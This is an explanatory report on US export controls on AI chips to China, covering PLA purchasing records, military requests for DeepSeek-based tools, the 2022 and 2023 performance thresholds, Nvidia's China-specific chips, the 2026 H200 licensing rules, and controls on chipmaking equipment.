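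The university's cybersecurity school had also rented two servers with eight H200s each for seven months. It wanted them for reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, and for fine-tuning, which trains a finished model further for a particular job. Baptista also found that a university institute had rented at least 24 A100s to simulate structures and fluid flow. Weapons designers do similar calculations, so AI chips are evidently good enough for some of that work despite their weakness in high-precision arithmetic.

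PLA universities have also sought advanced chips. In August 2025, the PLA's Air Force Medical University asked for eight H200s to train language models for medicine and for monitoring biological threats, according to Reuters' *How China Is Already Using Nvidia's Powerful H200 AI Chips* (2025).

### What the records leave out

Tenders and award notices show only that a buyer wanted a chip or that a supplier promised one. The New York Times pointed out that WireScreen's documents do not record the final delivery. John Costello, who wrote WireScreen's report, nevertheless told the newspaper that the data showed "directly and irrefutably" that American technology was equipping the Chinese military. Purchasing records alone cannot prove this. Some failed purchases may also have raised the total, if a unit posted its request again.

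There are reasons to think many of the chips arrived. Baptista noted that Chinese law requires public buyers to check that a supplier can fill the order before naming it the winner. In 2022 Sitonholy, then a high-ranking Nvidia partner, won a contract to supply accelerators to a Cyberspace Force unit. The Wire China's *How the PLA Has Tried to Get Around Chip Export Controls* could not establish whether Sitonholy had delivered them, but in 2024 the Commerce Department sanctioned the company for acquiring American goods to support the PLA's modernization.

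Patents are better evidence of use. In October 2025 Reuters reported that over the previous two years, academics at NUDT and the Seven Sons had filed 35 patent applications that mentioned the A100 and 15 AI-related ones that mentioned Huawei's competing Ascend chips. In June 2025 the PLA Rocket Force's engineering university applied for a patent on software that finds targets in satellite or aerial images, and wrote that it had trained the model on A100s.

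But Reuters could not tell when the chips had entered China. A laboratory that bought A100s in 2021 can keep using them for years, so its patents don't show whether the controls have failed.

A record can also be too vague to show which product the buyer wanted. The supercomputing center in Jinan has been on the Entity List since April 2021. In June 2026 it chose a supplier for "one batch" of Nvidia equipment worth about $22,000, including the RTX 5090, a graphics card. Radio Free Asia's *US-sanctioned Jinan Supercomputing Center still gets Nvidia AI products* (2026) explained that the standard card needs a license for export to China, but that Nvidia also makes special versions for the Chinese market. The purchasing notice did not specify which version the center was buying or how many cards.

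The Wire China's *Nvidia's China Partners and the PLA* found that at least 23 of Nvidia's listed Chinese partners had won contracts since 2022 from blacklisted or military-linked buyers. The records did not show that every deal involved Nvidia products, and one partner said that none of its deals had. Deals that did involve them were not necessarily illegal, because even a blacklisted university can legally buy some Nvidia products from Chinese sellers, provided the products were made outside the United States, are slow enough and contain few controlled parts.

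Secret contracts are a bigger gap, because none of these studies could include them and the most sensitive projects are the most likely to be secret. C4ADS (2026) wrote that its counts almost certainly understated the true volume, since it covered only about six months of government records and counted only chips that the documents named. That is probably right for the number of chips. How much the PLA relies on American chips is harder to estimate, because secret projects might use more of them than public ones do or might avoid them for security reasons.

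### Signs that buying became harder

Costello also found that the controls had hindered the PLA. The Jiangnan Institute of Computing Technology, a major Cyberspace Force research institute, had more difficulty getting chips after the 2022 and 2023 restrictions. It had to repost some failed requests for American AI technology in a different form. Military buyers also lowered some of their technical requirements. Costello told The New York Times that the controls created "a lot of friction," forced the PLA to compromise and slowed it down, but that it had needed only about a year to adapt.

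Some of that trouble may have come from a global shortage of Nvidia's best chips in 2023, when companies around the world rushed to build chatbots. But a shortage would not explain why military buyers hid American chips in Chinese-brand servers or bought through newly created companies. Senior Colonel Zhu Qichao, who leads a research center at NUDT, told Reuters in 2024 that American restrictions had affected the university's AI research "to some degree", and that it was determined to close the gap.

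The PLA also appears to be buying more Chinese hardware. Sunny Cheung of the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington research group, examined several hundred PLA tenders from six months of 2025 and concluded that the military was relying more on contractors that claimed to use only domestic hardware, such as Huawei's chips. Reuters could not independently confirm this shift, which would be a large change from 2020, when CSET found no public military orders for high-end Chinese AI chips. The controls probably contributed, but Beijing also had its own reasons for pressing Chinese organizations to buy domestic technology.

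### What the PLA wants AI to do

CSET's study of military-civil fusion used 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the PLA awarded in 2023 and 2024. CSET counted 1,560 winners and looked more closely at the 338 that won at least two contracts. Nearly three-quarters of those 338 were companies that reported no state ownership, but state-owned companies and defense-linked research institutions took 11 of the top 15 places.

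The sums were small compared with the several hundred billion dollars China spends on its military each year. The 2,090 contracts with a published value totaled $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each. CSET also used a broad definition of AI-related work that included virtual reality equipment and logistics systems.

The 2026 CSET report covers requests rather than awards. Probasco and colleagues used keywords and a language model to search a larger collection for AI-related requests from the same two years, and found more than 9,000. The model also translated the requests. The researchers then read a large share of the documents themselves and consulted the Chinese originals of those they analyzed.

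The records include requests for nearly every military use of AI that BIS had named. The PLA wanted software to combine reports from many sensors, suggest targets and help commanders plan. Chinese military leaders distrust their own officers' judgment, which may make such software especially attractive. One request was for a system to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Others were for tools to find ships and submarines, interfere with satellite communications and make deepfakes. The PLA also sought a good deal of routine security equipment, such as cameras and license plate readers for military bases.

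Most of these projects had small budgets, and many had deadlines of three to six months. The researchers took this as a sign that the projects were experiments and prototypes. They found no requests for major weapons systems and could not tell whether any of the projects had worked. Their evidence is hard for others to check because the notices are no longer online and the researchers withheld references to individual documents.

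### Military uses of DeepSeek

In 2025 the PLA began asking for tools built on commercial Chinese language models, especially those of DeepSeek, a Hangzhou company that publishes its models' weights. Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*, written by Cheung and published that October, found dozens of PLA purchasing documents from the previous six months seeking DeepSeek models. Private companies had won most of the contracts. The documents were a tiny share of the PLA's purchasing, since its purchasing site posts about 25,000 notices a day. Reuters saw a dozen military tenders from 2025 that mentioned DeepSeek and only one that mentioned Qwen, a rival model from Alibaba.

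Chinese military units requested AI for jobs ranging from office work to combat. McFaul and Bresnick's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute* describes a unit that wanted DeepSeek to translate, write documents, compare images and analyze flight paths. Another request sought a system to command groups of uncrewed vehicles. In March 2025, a unit in Anhui province wanted a cyber range (a simulated network for practicing attacks and defenses) that could use DeepSeek for "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".

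Researchers at Xi'an Technological University claimed that their DeepSeek-based system could assess 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, which they thought would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. Fast assessments are also of little use if they are poor, and some Chinese military experts doubted the quality of DeepSeek's advice. According to the Jamestown Foundation, researchers at a PLA artillery academy considered DeepSeek's R1 model too big for small autonomous platforms in the field. They thought the V3 model was more suitable, but warned that it reasoned less deeply and sometimes gave dangerous tactical advice, such as choosing targets too aggressively.

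### Whether a small number of chips matters

Nvidia has consistently dismissed concerns about military use of its chips. Jensen Huang, its chief executive until November 2026, said that the PLA "simply can't rely" on American chips. Nvidia told The Wire China that it was "silly" to suggest that the PLA relied on "a few dozen second-hand GPUs", saying China had more than enough chips of its own for military purposes. Its spokesman John Rizzo told The New York Times that advanced AI systems typically run on 100,000 chips or more. He had earlier told Reuters that restricted chips would be useless to a military without Nvidia's support, software and maintenance.

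Rizzo's point about scale is correct for training a leading model. DeepSeek reported that training V3, on which it based R1, took about 2.8 million hours of chip time. A server with eight of the same chips would need about 40 years to do the same training. Nothing in the public records suggests that the PLA has assembled enough American chips to train a leading model of its own.

The Chinese military needs far fewer chips to use a model than to train one. A server with eight H200s has more than 1,100 gigabytes of memory, so it can run all of DeepSeek's R1, whose 671 billion weights occupy about 671 gigabytes. In Bloomberg's *Nvidia's AI Chips Sought by Chinese Labs With Ties to Military*, Bloomberg Economics analyst Michael Deng called a server of this kind "research lab-scale" but thought it was enough to adapt a leading open-weight model for cyber operations or autonomous weapons. In May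 2025 a PLA laboratory asked for 16 H100s to use with DeepSeek and Qwen models, according to McFaul and Bresnick. It wanted to model the radio and infrared characteristics of objects, which can help sensors recognize them.

"A few dozen" also looks too low. C4ADS counted 56 restricted chips in about six months at universities and institutes alone, and NUDT's cluster of 474 machines would hold hundreds of AI chips if most of the machines had one each. However, most individual requests were as small as Nvidia suggested. Bloomberg found at least seven military-linked universities seeking H200s but saw no sign that they wanted large numbers.

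China's own chip supply gives Nvidia a better argument. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions* (Bresnick, 2026) cited a report that Huawei would make only 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, far too few for China's technology companies but plenty for an army that orders chips by the dozen. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission found in November 2026 that Chinese AI chips still trailed Nvidia's, according to AsiaOne's *China seeks advanced Nvidia chips for AI weapons despite US curbs* (2026). This helps explain why military buyers keep asking for American chips. But a unit that had to use Huawei chips could still do much of the same work, more slowly or with more chips.

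If Nvidia is right about this, keeping individual servers from the PLA gains the United States relatively little. CSET counters that the PLA also benefits from American chips that others use. McFaul and Bresnick argued in April 2026 that China's commercial laboratories build the country's best models, that many of those models were trained on American chips, and that the PLA then adopts them. Slowing the laboratories would therefore also slow the PLA.

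The purchasing records support part of this argument by showing that military units want commercial models, particularly DeepSeek's. The evidence about training is strong but comes from other sources. According to The Wire China, the research group Epoch AI found that over 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware.

The purchasing records cannot be used to test the last step of the argument, the inference that slower laboratories mean a weaker military. Much of what the PLA has requested, such as translation and document writing, does not need the newest model. PLA researchers praise DeepSeek partly because it needs less computing power and can run on Huawei's chips. Once a company publishes a model's weights, the PLA can keep using them whatever happens to the chip supply.

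Some of those weights are also American. The DeepSeek model that the PLA laboratory wanted to run on its 16 H100s had 70 billion weights, so it was probably DeepSeek's retrained version of Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta. No limit on chip sales to China would have stopped the PLA from getting the original Llama.

CSET's argument is more persuasive for harder tasks like planning cyberattacks or coordinating large groups of drones, where a better model could make a real difference. Bresnick accepted that many computer vision tasks do not require advanced chips and described the controls as a way to give the Pentagon more time. The argument also gives Washington a military reason to slow down China's civilian companies.

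## Performance limits on chips sold to China

The October 2022 controls applied to every buyer in China, so their effect depended on which chips they covered. Chinese companies also buy American chips for video games, phones and office servers. The Bureau of Industry and Security did not want to interfere unduly with commercial trade, so it set performance limits meant to separate the chips that train large AI models from the rest. Nvidia twice designed new chips that fell just outside those limits.

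### The test of October 2022

Under the first rule, a chip needed a license only if it reached the limits for both computing speed and data transfer with other chips. BIS measured computing speed by multiplying the trillions of operations a chip could perform each second by the bit length of the numbers used. The limit was 4,800, which a chip could reach with 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers or 600 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Most AI chips handle 8-bit numbers about twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the score is usually about the same for both. The data transfer limit was 600 gigabytes a second, totaled across the chip's connections to all other chips except memory.

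Nvidia's A100 only just met both conditions. It performs 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, for a score of 4,992, and its connections carry exactly 600 gigabytes a second.

BIS had good reason to consider connection speed, because slow connections between chips hold up training. The second condition also exempted fast chips that people mostly use alone. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a gaming graphics card released the same month, scored about 5,300 but had no fast link to other cards, so it stayed legal to sell in China.

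The double test was also easy to get around, because slowing a chip's connections was enough to exempt it. Within weeks Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, an A100 with its connections slowed to 400 gigabytes a second. In March 2023 it did the same with its newer H100, slowing the connections from 900 gigabytes a second to 400 to make the H800. Both chips kept the originals' full processing speed for AI.

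The slower connections hindered the training of large models less than BIS had presumably hoped. They link the chips inside one server, usually eight. Data moving between servers travels over a separate network that is several times slower still, so anyone training a large model already has to limit traffic and schedule calculations to run while data is in transit. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Its engineers reserved 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip for moving data, which left fewer for calculation, though they would have needed to reserve some on H100s too.

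### Total processing performance and density

In October 2023 BIS dropped the connection test, so speed alone could subject a chip to control. CSIS's *Updated October 7 Semiconductor Export Controls* describes the revision as aimed largely at the A800 and H800, along with Intel's Gaudi2.

Companies had asked BIS for more notice of such changes. BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. The new rule was to take effect on November 17, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *More Products and Countries Added to Export Restrictions on Advanced Chips*, but on October 23 the government told Nvidia that the license requirement already applied to its main AI chips.

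The revised rule uses two formulas:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

Performance density = TPP ÷ applicable die area in square millimeters

TPP stands for total processing performance. MacTOPS is how many trillion times per second a chip can multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total, which is the basic step in multiplying large tables of numbers. The formula doubles MacTOPS because chipmakers count the multiplication and the addition as separate operations. In practice, the score is the chip's advertised speed multiplied by the bit length, as in 2022. A chip's TPP is its highest score at any bit length, excluding advertised speeds that assume the chip can skip over zeros.

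The die is the piece of silicon that holds the circuits. BIS counts only the area of logic circuits made with modern three-dimensional transistors, so a designer cannot lower a chip's density by adding cheap silicon from an older factory.

These measures define two classes of restricted data-center chip:

| Class | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| 3A090.a | 4,800 or more | Any |
| 3A090.a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
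| 3A090.b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| 3A090.b | 1,600 to under 4,800 | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

The limits for the stricter class again seem to have been based on the A100, whose TPP of 4,992 and density of 6.04 are both slightly above them.

BIS added density because buyers could otherwise get around a limit on each chip by purchasing more, smaller chips. If a company split the A100's design into three equal chips, each would have a TPP of 1,664, far below 4,800, and with no limit on connection speed the buyer could link them together again. But each would also have a third of the area, so its density would still be 6.04 and it would still need a license. The company would have to split the design into four to get below 1,600, and the buyer would then need four times as many chips, plus the extra wiring and power.

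Chips that are neither designed nor marketed for data centers are exempt from both classes if their TPP is below 4,800, regardless of their performance density. This exemption covers most gaming cards. The RTX 4090 was now over the limit, so Nvidia replaced it in China with the RTX 4090 D, which was about a tenth slower and had a TPP of about 4,700.

BIS created a license exception for borderline products called Notified Advanced Computing. It covered the 3A090.b class and the few consumer chips above 4,800. The seller had to notify BIS 25 days before shipping to China, and BIS decided whether the sale could go ahead or needed a license. This let officials stop a new chip that complied with the rule's wording but defeated its purpose. Other sales to China of chips in either class faced a presumption of denial.

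### The H20

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, fell outside even the notification band. Nvidia made it from the same silicon as the H100 but disabled most of its arithmetic capacity. The speeds in this table are Nvidia's figures for the most powerful version of each chip, and the last two columns show each chip's results on the two tests.

| Chip | 16-bit operations per second (trillions) | Connections (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) | Die area (mm²) | TPP | Density | 2022 test | 2023 test |
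|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 600 | 2,039 | 826 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Restricted | Restricted |
| A800 | 312 | 400 | 2,039 | 826 | 4,992 | 6.0 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H100 | 989 | 900 | 3,350 | 814 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Restricted | Restricted |
| H800 | 989 | 400 | 3,350 | 814 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Allowed | Restricted |
| H20 | 148 | 900 | 4,000 | 814 | 2,368 | 2.9 | Allowed | Allowed |
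| H200 | 989 | 900 | 4,800 | 814 | 15,824 | 19.4 | Restricted | Restricted |

The H20 had a TPP of 2,368 and a density of 2.9. It would have needed a license or a notification if its TPP had reached 2,400 or its density had reached 3.2, with the other figure unchanged. Nvidia left itself a margin of about 1 percent on the first limit and 9 percent on the second.

The density rule did make the H20 expensive to produce. A chip with that TPP needs at least 740 square millimeters of modern silicon to stay below the density limit of 3.2, so Nvidia had to use a die almost as large as the H100's for a chip about 15 percent as fast. The H20 was still popular, and Nvidia could legally sell it in China without a license until after Biden left office.

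### What the formula leaves out

The H20's connections are more than twice as fast as the H800's, because BIS had stopped limiting their speed. Neither version of the rule limited memory bandwidth, the rate at which a chip can read data from its own memory, and the H20's is higher than the H100's.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a chip is running a finished model. A language model writes its answer one word fragment at a time, and for each fragment the chip has to read the model's weights from memory. If a model has 70 billion weights of one byte each, the H20 needs about 17.5 milliseconds to read them all, so it can generate at most 57 fragments a second for a single user, compared with 48 for the H100. The arithmetic for each fragment takes the H20 only about half a millisecond, so its processing units are idle nearly all the time, and faster ones would make no difference.

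A chip serving many customers can read the weights once and use them for several people's answers at the same time. In this simplified example, the H20 then reaches its arithmetic limit at about 37 simultaneous users and the H100 at nearly 300, so a busy service would still prefer the H100. But the chip also has to store and reread a record of each user's conversation, which can be long. These records take up memory and bandwidth and cannot be shared between users, so in practice the H20's disadvantage is often smaller than in this example.

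The basic H20 also has more memory than the H100, 96 gigabytes compared with 80. A server with eight H20s can therefore hold all 671 gigabytes of DeepSeek's R1, while one with eight H100s cannot.

In training, by contrast, a chip processes thousands of fragments of existing text together. It reads each weight once and uses it thousands of times, so its arithmetic speed limits how fast it can train a model. Under ideal conditions, a thousand H100s would train GPT-3 in less than four days, compared with about twelve for the same number of A100s and more than three weeks for H20s. BIS's formula therefore served its purpose fairly well in 2023, when officials were mainly worried about training.

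The distinction between training a model and running it has become less clear since then. Reinforcement learning requires a model to write many trial answers, so much of the training consists of running the model. Models that reason at length before answering also need far more computing every time someone uses them. Both changes made the H20 more valuable than its TPP implied.

The limits also apply to each chip separately and do not cap the total. About seven H20s perform as much arithmetic as one H100. A Chinese company with enough money and electricity could make up for weak chips by buying more of them.

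### The H20 ban and its reversal

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a license to sell China the H20 or any other chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, connection speed or a combination of the two. The formula in the published rules did not include these features. Officials imposed the requirement by letter and left the published thresholds unchanged. They cited the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

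The ban lasted about three months. Becher (2025) wrote in *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China* that the administration quietly reversed itself and assured Nvidia that shipments could resume. In August, Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15 percent of their revenue from chip sales to China in exchange for licenses, according to the Associated Press in *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026).

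Security had become one consideration among several. Caixin Global's *Nvidia Welcomes US Nod to Sell H200 AI Chips in China* (2025) reported that Washington had used H20 licenses as leverage in talks with Beijing about tariffs and rare earths, metals that American manufacturers need and whose supply China dominates. Taking a share of the revenue does nothing to keep a chip out of a supercomputer, so if the April warning was right, the August deal did not reduce the risk.

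### The terms for H200 sales

On December 8, 2025, President Donald Trump announced that approved Chinese customers could buy the H200. He had also considered allowing a chip from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, according to *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips*. Allowing the H200 was still a much bigger concession than allowing the H20. The H200 has the same computing speed as the H100 and faster memory. Tom's Hardware's *US eases Nvidia export restrictions* put its performance at roughly six times the H20's.

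The January 2026 rule that carried out the decision, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), left the 2023 thresholds in place, so the H200 still needs a license. But BIS now reviews applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule added memory bandwidth to the published limits for AI chips, with a ceiling more than 60 percent above the H20's bandwidth. The new ceilings are just above the specifications of AMD's MI325X, which has a TPP of about 20,900.

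An applicant has to meet several conditions. Exports must not delay orders from American customers or take up factory capacity needed for them. For each product, the seller may ship to China no more than half the total computing power it has shipped to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment. The buyer must not be a military user, and it must describe its physical security and screen anyone who rents the chips remotely.

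The volume condition caps a chip's sales to China at half its US sales, which rules out chips made only for China, such as the A800, H800 and H20. BIS also limited the policy to chips already on sale in the United States in January 2026. But the cap allows large sales of the H200. *Regulations and implications of selling NVIDIA's H200 chips* cites an estimate by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, that Nvidia may have sold around two million in the United States. China could then receive about a million, with as much arithmetic power as nearly seven million H20s.

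The security conditions rely heavily on the buyer's own statements. Chinese military units have obtained chips through small middlemen, and a truthful certificate from the first buyer does not prevent a later resale. BIS also barred cloud companies and their customers from passing on model weights trained on the chips to anyone not named in the license application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a cloud customer from publishing an open-weight model. The PLA gets DeepSeek's models through this kind of open release. But the condition applies only where the buyer rents out computing, so a company that uses its H200s solely for its own models could still publish the weights.

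The chips must also pass through the United States on their way to China. TSMC makes them in Taiwan, but the case-by-case policy covers only exports from the United States, and a direct shipment from Taiwan to China would still face a presumption of denial. Routing them through the United States makes the laboratory tests possible and lets the government collect a 25 percent tariff when they enter the country. The US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, which may be why the administration taxes the chips as imports.

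H200 sales to China started slowly. In late February 2026 a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any (Bloomberg Government, *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says*, 2026). A day later Nvidia said it had a license for a small number (Bloomberg Law, *Nvidia Gets US License for Small Amount of H200 Exports to China*, 2026). In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees BIS, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*, 2026).

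Washington cleared ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Beijing held back most imports. American caution does not seem to have been the main obstacle to the sales. Three people told The Information that Kessler had pressed staff to approve them faster, according to *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. ByteDance and Tencent received their first deliveries in August. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reported that each company's US license was thought to allow up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

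### What China may buy in December 2026

Nvidia sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips from the H200's generation to China in the quarter that ended on October 25, 2026. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) quoted Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, as saying that the company was no longer shipping them. Kress did not explain why or say whether the halt was permanent. Several large Chinese internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s by then.

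The 2023 thresholds have outlasted these policy changes. In June 2026 the law firm Holland & Knight (2026) described guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) confirming that chips in both 3A090 classes still needed a license for any company headquartered in China, wherever it operates. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), issued in November, restated that requirement. The rule also uses TPP to limit how much computing foreign data centers may rent to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as a combined TPP of 12 million, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

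A Chinese company without military ties can therefore buy most chips below the 2023 limits without a license. Sellers can also apply for licenses to supply it with chips up to the level of the H200 and MI325X, though Nvidia is not currently supplying its chips in that range. License applications for faster chips, including the Blackwell generation, still face a presumption of denial.

The H200 policy let China buy more powerful chips after American customers had moved on to better ones, which is close to the sliding scale that Sullivan rejected in 2022. Under Biden, BIS kept the main limit at the level of a 2020 chip while Nvidia's products exceeded it by a growing margin.

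### The argument over selling weaker chips

Supporters of these sales want Chinese developers to keep depending on American technology. Nvidia's chips run CUDA, a software platform that programmers were using for AI long before ChatGPT. Moving a large project to Huawei's chips means rewriting and retesting a lot of code. A company that has done that work has less reason to switch back, and its engineers will fix bugs and write tools that improve Huawei's system for other customers. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said in a July 2025 television interview that the United States should sell China enough to get its developers hooked, and described the H20 as only Nvidia's fourth-best chip.

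Huang has long made a similar case. *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (Technopolis News, 2026) quotes him calling it "a disservice to our country" to concede the Chinese market. Revenue from China also helps American companies pay for research. Soon after the 2022 rule, a member of Congress passed on to BIS a constituent's similar warning that foreign suppliers, including Chinese ones, would replace American products.

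There is some evidence for the warning. Caixin Global reported that the Chinese chip designer Cambricon increased its revenue by more than 4,300 percent in the first half of 2025, from a very small base to about $400 million. But Nvidia made six times that amount from its licensed sales to China in a single quarter of 2026, while Beijing was restricting imports.

Opponents reply that Chinese AI companies lack computing power more than anything else, and that selling it to them helps them catch up. The chips keep working whether or not their owners still depend on Nvidia, and the PLA may obtain the models trained on them. The Associated Press noted concerns that China would use the H200 to build AI products that threaten American security.

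The effect of selling American chips to China depends largely on whether they replace Chinese chips or add to them. Huawei cannot meet Chinese demand, so it can sell everything it makes, and most Nvidia chips add to China's total. If Huawei could make as many chips as it wanted, every Nvidia sale would take a customer away from it. Nvidia's presence might still slow the spread of Huawei's software, but this benefit would take years to appear, while the extra computing power is available at once.

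Beijing's behavior also counts against the dependence argument. Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, told reporters that the Chinese government would rather build demand for its own chip industry than keep relying on better Nvidia hardware, according to Technopolis News. A government set on self-sufficiency can allow imports while it needs them and cut them off later.

The case for selling the H20 is stronger than the case for selling the H200. Huawei's Ascend 910C, already available in 2025, can on paper perform about five times as many 16-bit operations a second as the H20. Selling the H20 therefore gave China little new ability to train models, although the chip's fast memory and familiar software made it very useful for running them. The H200 is faster than the 910C, has better memory and works with the software Chinese laboratories already use, so it helps with both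 training and running models.

China's dependence on American chips can also give Washington leverage, as the talks over rare earths showed. But a threat to stop the supply works only if China believes the United States might do it, and that belief gives Chinese companies good reason to look for another supplier. The United States gave them that reason in 2025, when it banned sales of the H20 and then allowed them again within three months.

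## Controls on chipmaking equipment and foreign factories

In September 2022, it emerged that the US government had stopped Nvidia and AMD from selling their best chips to China. Many critics argued that this would help Chinese AI chip designers, because companies like Alibaba and Tencent would have to buy Chinese chips. Before 2022, these designers had few customers because Nvidia's chips were better, and without more customers they could not afford to catch up. Gregory Allen accepted this reasoning in his analysis for CSIS, but treated the September ban as only the first part of a larger policy.

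BIS issued the rest of the controls on October 7. To replace Nvidia's chips, a Chinese company would need software to design its own, a factory to make them, and machines and spare parts to keep the factory running. The new rule restricted China's access to all of these and to the Americans who knew how to use them.

### Software, machines, parts and people

Engineers lay out a chip's billions of transistors with electronic design automation software, most of it made by three US-based firms. About 28 Chinese chip design and supercomputing organizations on the Entity List already faced a presumption of denial for this software. Other Chinese designers could still legally obtain most of it, and some could use pirated copies. BIS mainly restricted what these designers could do with the software, by requiring foreign factories to get a license before making advanced AI chips for them. In May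 2025, the Trump administration required licenses for most sales of design software to China, but dropped the requirement in July as part of a trade truce.

For machines, BIS created a new code, 3B090, covering certain advanced equipment that now needed a license for any buyer in China. A second control depended on the factory. The Bureau of Industry and Security set these thresholds for what counted as an advanced one:

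| Type of chip | Purpose | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | Calculation | Non-planar transistors at 16 or 14 nanometers or below |
| DRAM | Short-term memory | Half-pitch of 18 nanometers or less |
| NAND | Long-term storage | 128 layers or more |

The nanometer figure for a logic chip once measured part of the transistor but is now mostly a name for a manufacturing generation. Lower numbers mean denser chips. In a non-planar transistor, the channel that carries the current stands up from the silicon like a fin or has the controlling electrode wrapped around it. Half-pitch is half the distance between neighboring lines in a memory chip.

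Sellers needed a license to send anything under US jurisdiction to a factory in China that they knew made advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS, 2022) said in a public briefing that this covered "any U.S. tools or components". BIS reviewed applications for Chinese-owned factories with a presumption of denial and those for foreign-owned factories case by case. It also restricted parts for Chinese companies that were trying to build chipmaking machines themselves. Allen thought the American advantage would last longest here, because China would have to reproduce seven decades of work.

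The controls covered Americans' work as well as American goods. US law already let the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restrict Americans' help to foreign nuclear and missile programs. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) declared that helping to make advanced chips in China could amount to such help, even if the person could not tell what the chips were for. American citizens, residents and companies therefore needed a license to supply or service even a wholly foreign machine in an advanced Chinese factory. Chipmaking machines need constant attention from the manufacturer's engineers, and American equipment companies pulled their staff out of the Chinese memory maker YMTC within days.

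China's leading contract chipmaker, SMIC, began mass-producing 14-nanometer chips in late 2019, about five years after Intel. By setting the logic threshold at 14 nanometers, BIS cut off American supplies to a production line that was already running. Allen described the policy as "strangling with an intent to kill". He also noted that China, expecting such a ban, had been buying far more equipment than its factories needed.

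### A Chinese design in a Taiwanese factory

Suppose a start-up in Shanghai designs a data-center chip that exceeds BIS's performance limits and asks TSMC to make it in Taiwan. The start-up is not on the Entity List, and neither company is American.

The start-up's first obstacle is that, if it created its design file with American software, the 2022 rule requires a US license to send the file out of China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) justified this unusual requirement by pointing to earlier Chinese-designed chips that had ended up supporting the Chinese military. BIS can do little to punish a company in Shanghai, but the rule also forbids TSMC to work with a file that left China without the license.

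The finished chip needs a license too, under the foreign direct product rule. The rule applies if the factory uses American technology or major equipment derived from it, the chip exceeds the performance limits, and TSMC knows that the chip is going to China or into a computer bound for China. Every advanced factory meets the first condition, and the other two are also met here, so TSMC has to apply to BIS, which will presumably refuse. If TSMC ships the chip anyway, it risks losing the American machines and parts it needs for all its other customers.

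If the start-up's chip were below the limits, TSMC could make it without a license. But if the customer were one of 28 organizations that BIS singled out on the Entity List in October 2022, including Phytium and NUDT, TSMC would need a license however slow the chip was. Allen was surprised that the list did not include Cambricon, one of China's best AI chip designers. BIS added Cambricon that December and 13 more organizations in October 2023, including the chip designers Biren and Moore Threads.

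The factory has to rely on its customer for much of this information, and a dishonest customer could understate a chip's performance or hide who would receive it. BIS published a model certificate for customers to sign, but warned that a certificate alone was not a thorough check.

### Dutch and Japanese machines

Chip factories use machines from Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States. Japan's Tokyo Electron competes with the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research in making machines that deposit and etch thin layers of material. Lithography machines, which print the circuit by shining light through a patterned mask, come almost entirely from ASML in the Netherlands and from Nikon and Canon in Japan. If American companies alone had stopped selling to China, their foreign competitors would have taken much of the business.

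ASML's best machines, which the Netherlands keeps out of China, use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light and can print lines about 13 nanometers wide in one exposure. The company's older immersion machines shine deep ultraviolet (DUV) light through a film of water and can print lines about 40 nanometers wide. But a factory can print finer lines with a DUV machine by dividing the pattern among several exposures, a technique called multipatterning. A ban on EUV machines alone therefore could not stop China from making chips more advanced than the 14-nanometer generation.

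The United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an arrangement in January 2023, according to CSIS. Neither ally named China in its rules, and both took months to put them into effect.

| In effect | Country | What came under control |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Japan | 23 types of equipment, including machines for cleaning, deposition, etching and lithography |
| September 2023 | Netherlands | ASML's more advanced immersion DUV machines and some deposition equipment |
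| November 2023 | United States | Several dozen more items, including some older Dutch DUV machines |
| September 2024 | Netherlands | The same older DUV machines |
| April 2025 | Netherlands | Some measuring and inspection equipment |

The equipment controls that the United States added in 2023 mostly matched those Japan and the Netherlands already had. But it went beyond the Dutch limits on certain deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography machines, and the Netherlands took almost a year to follow.

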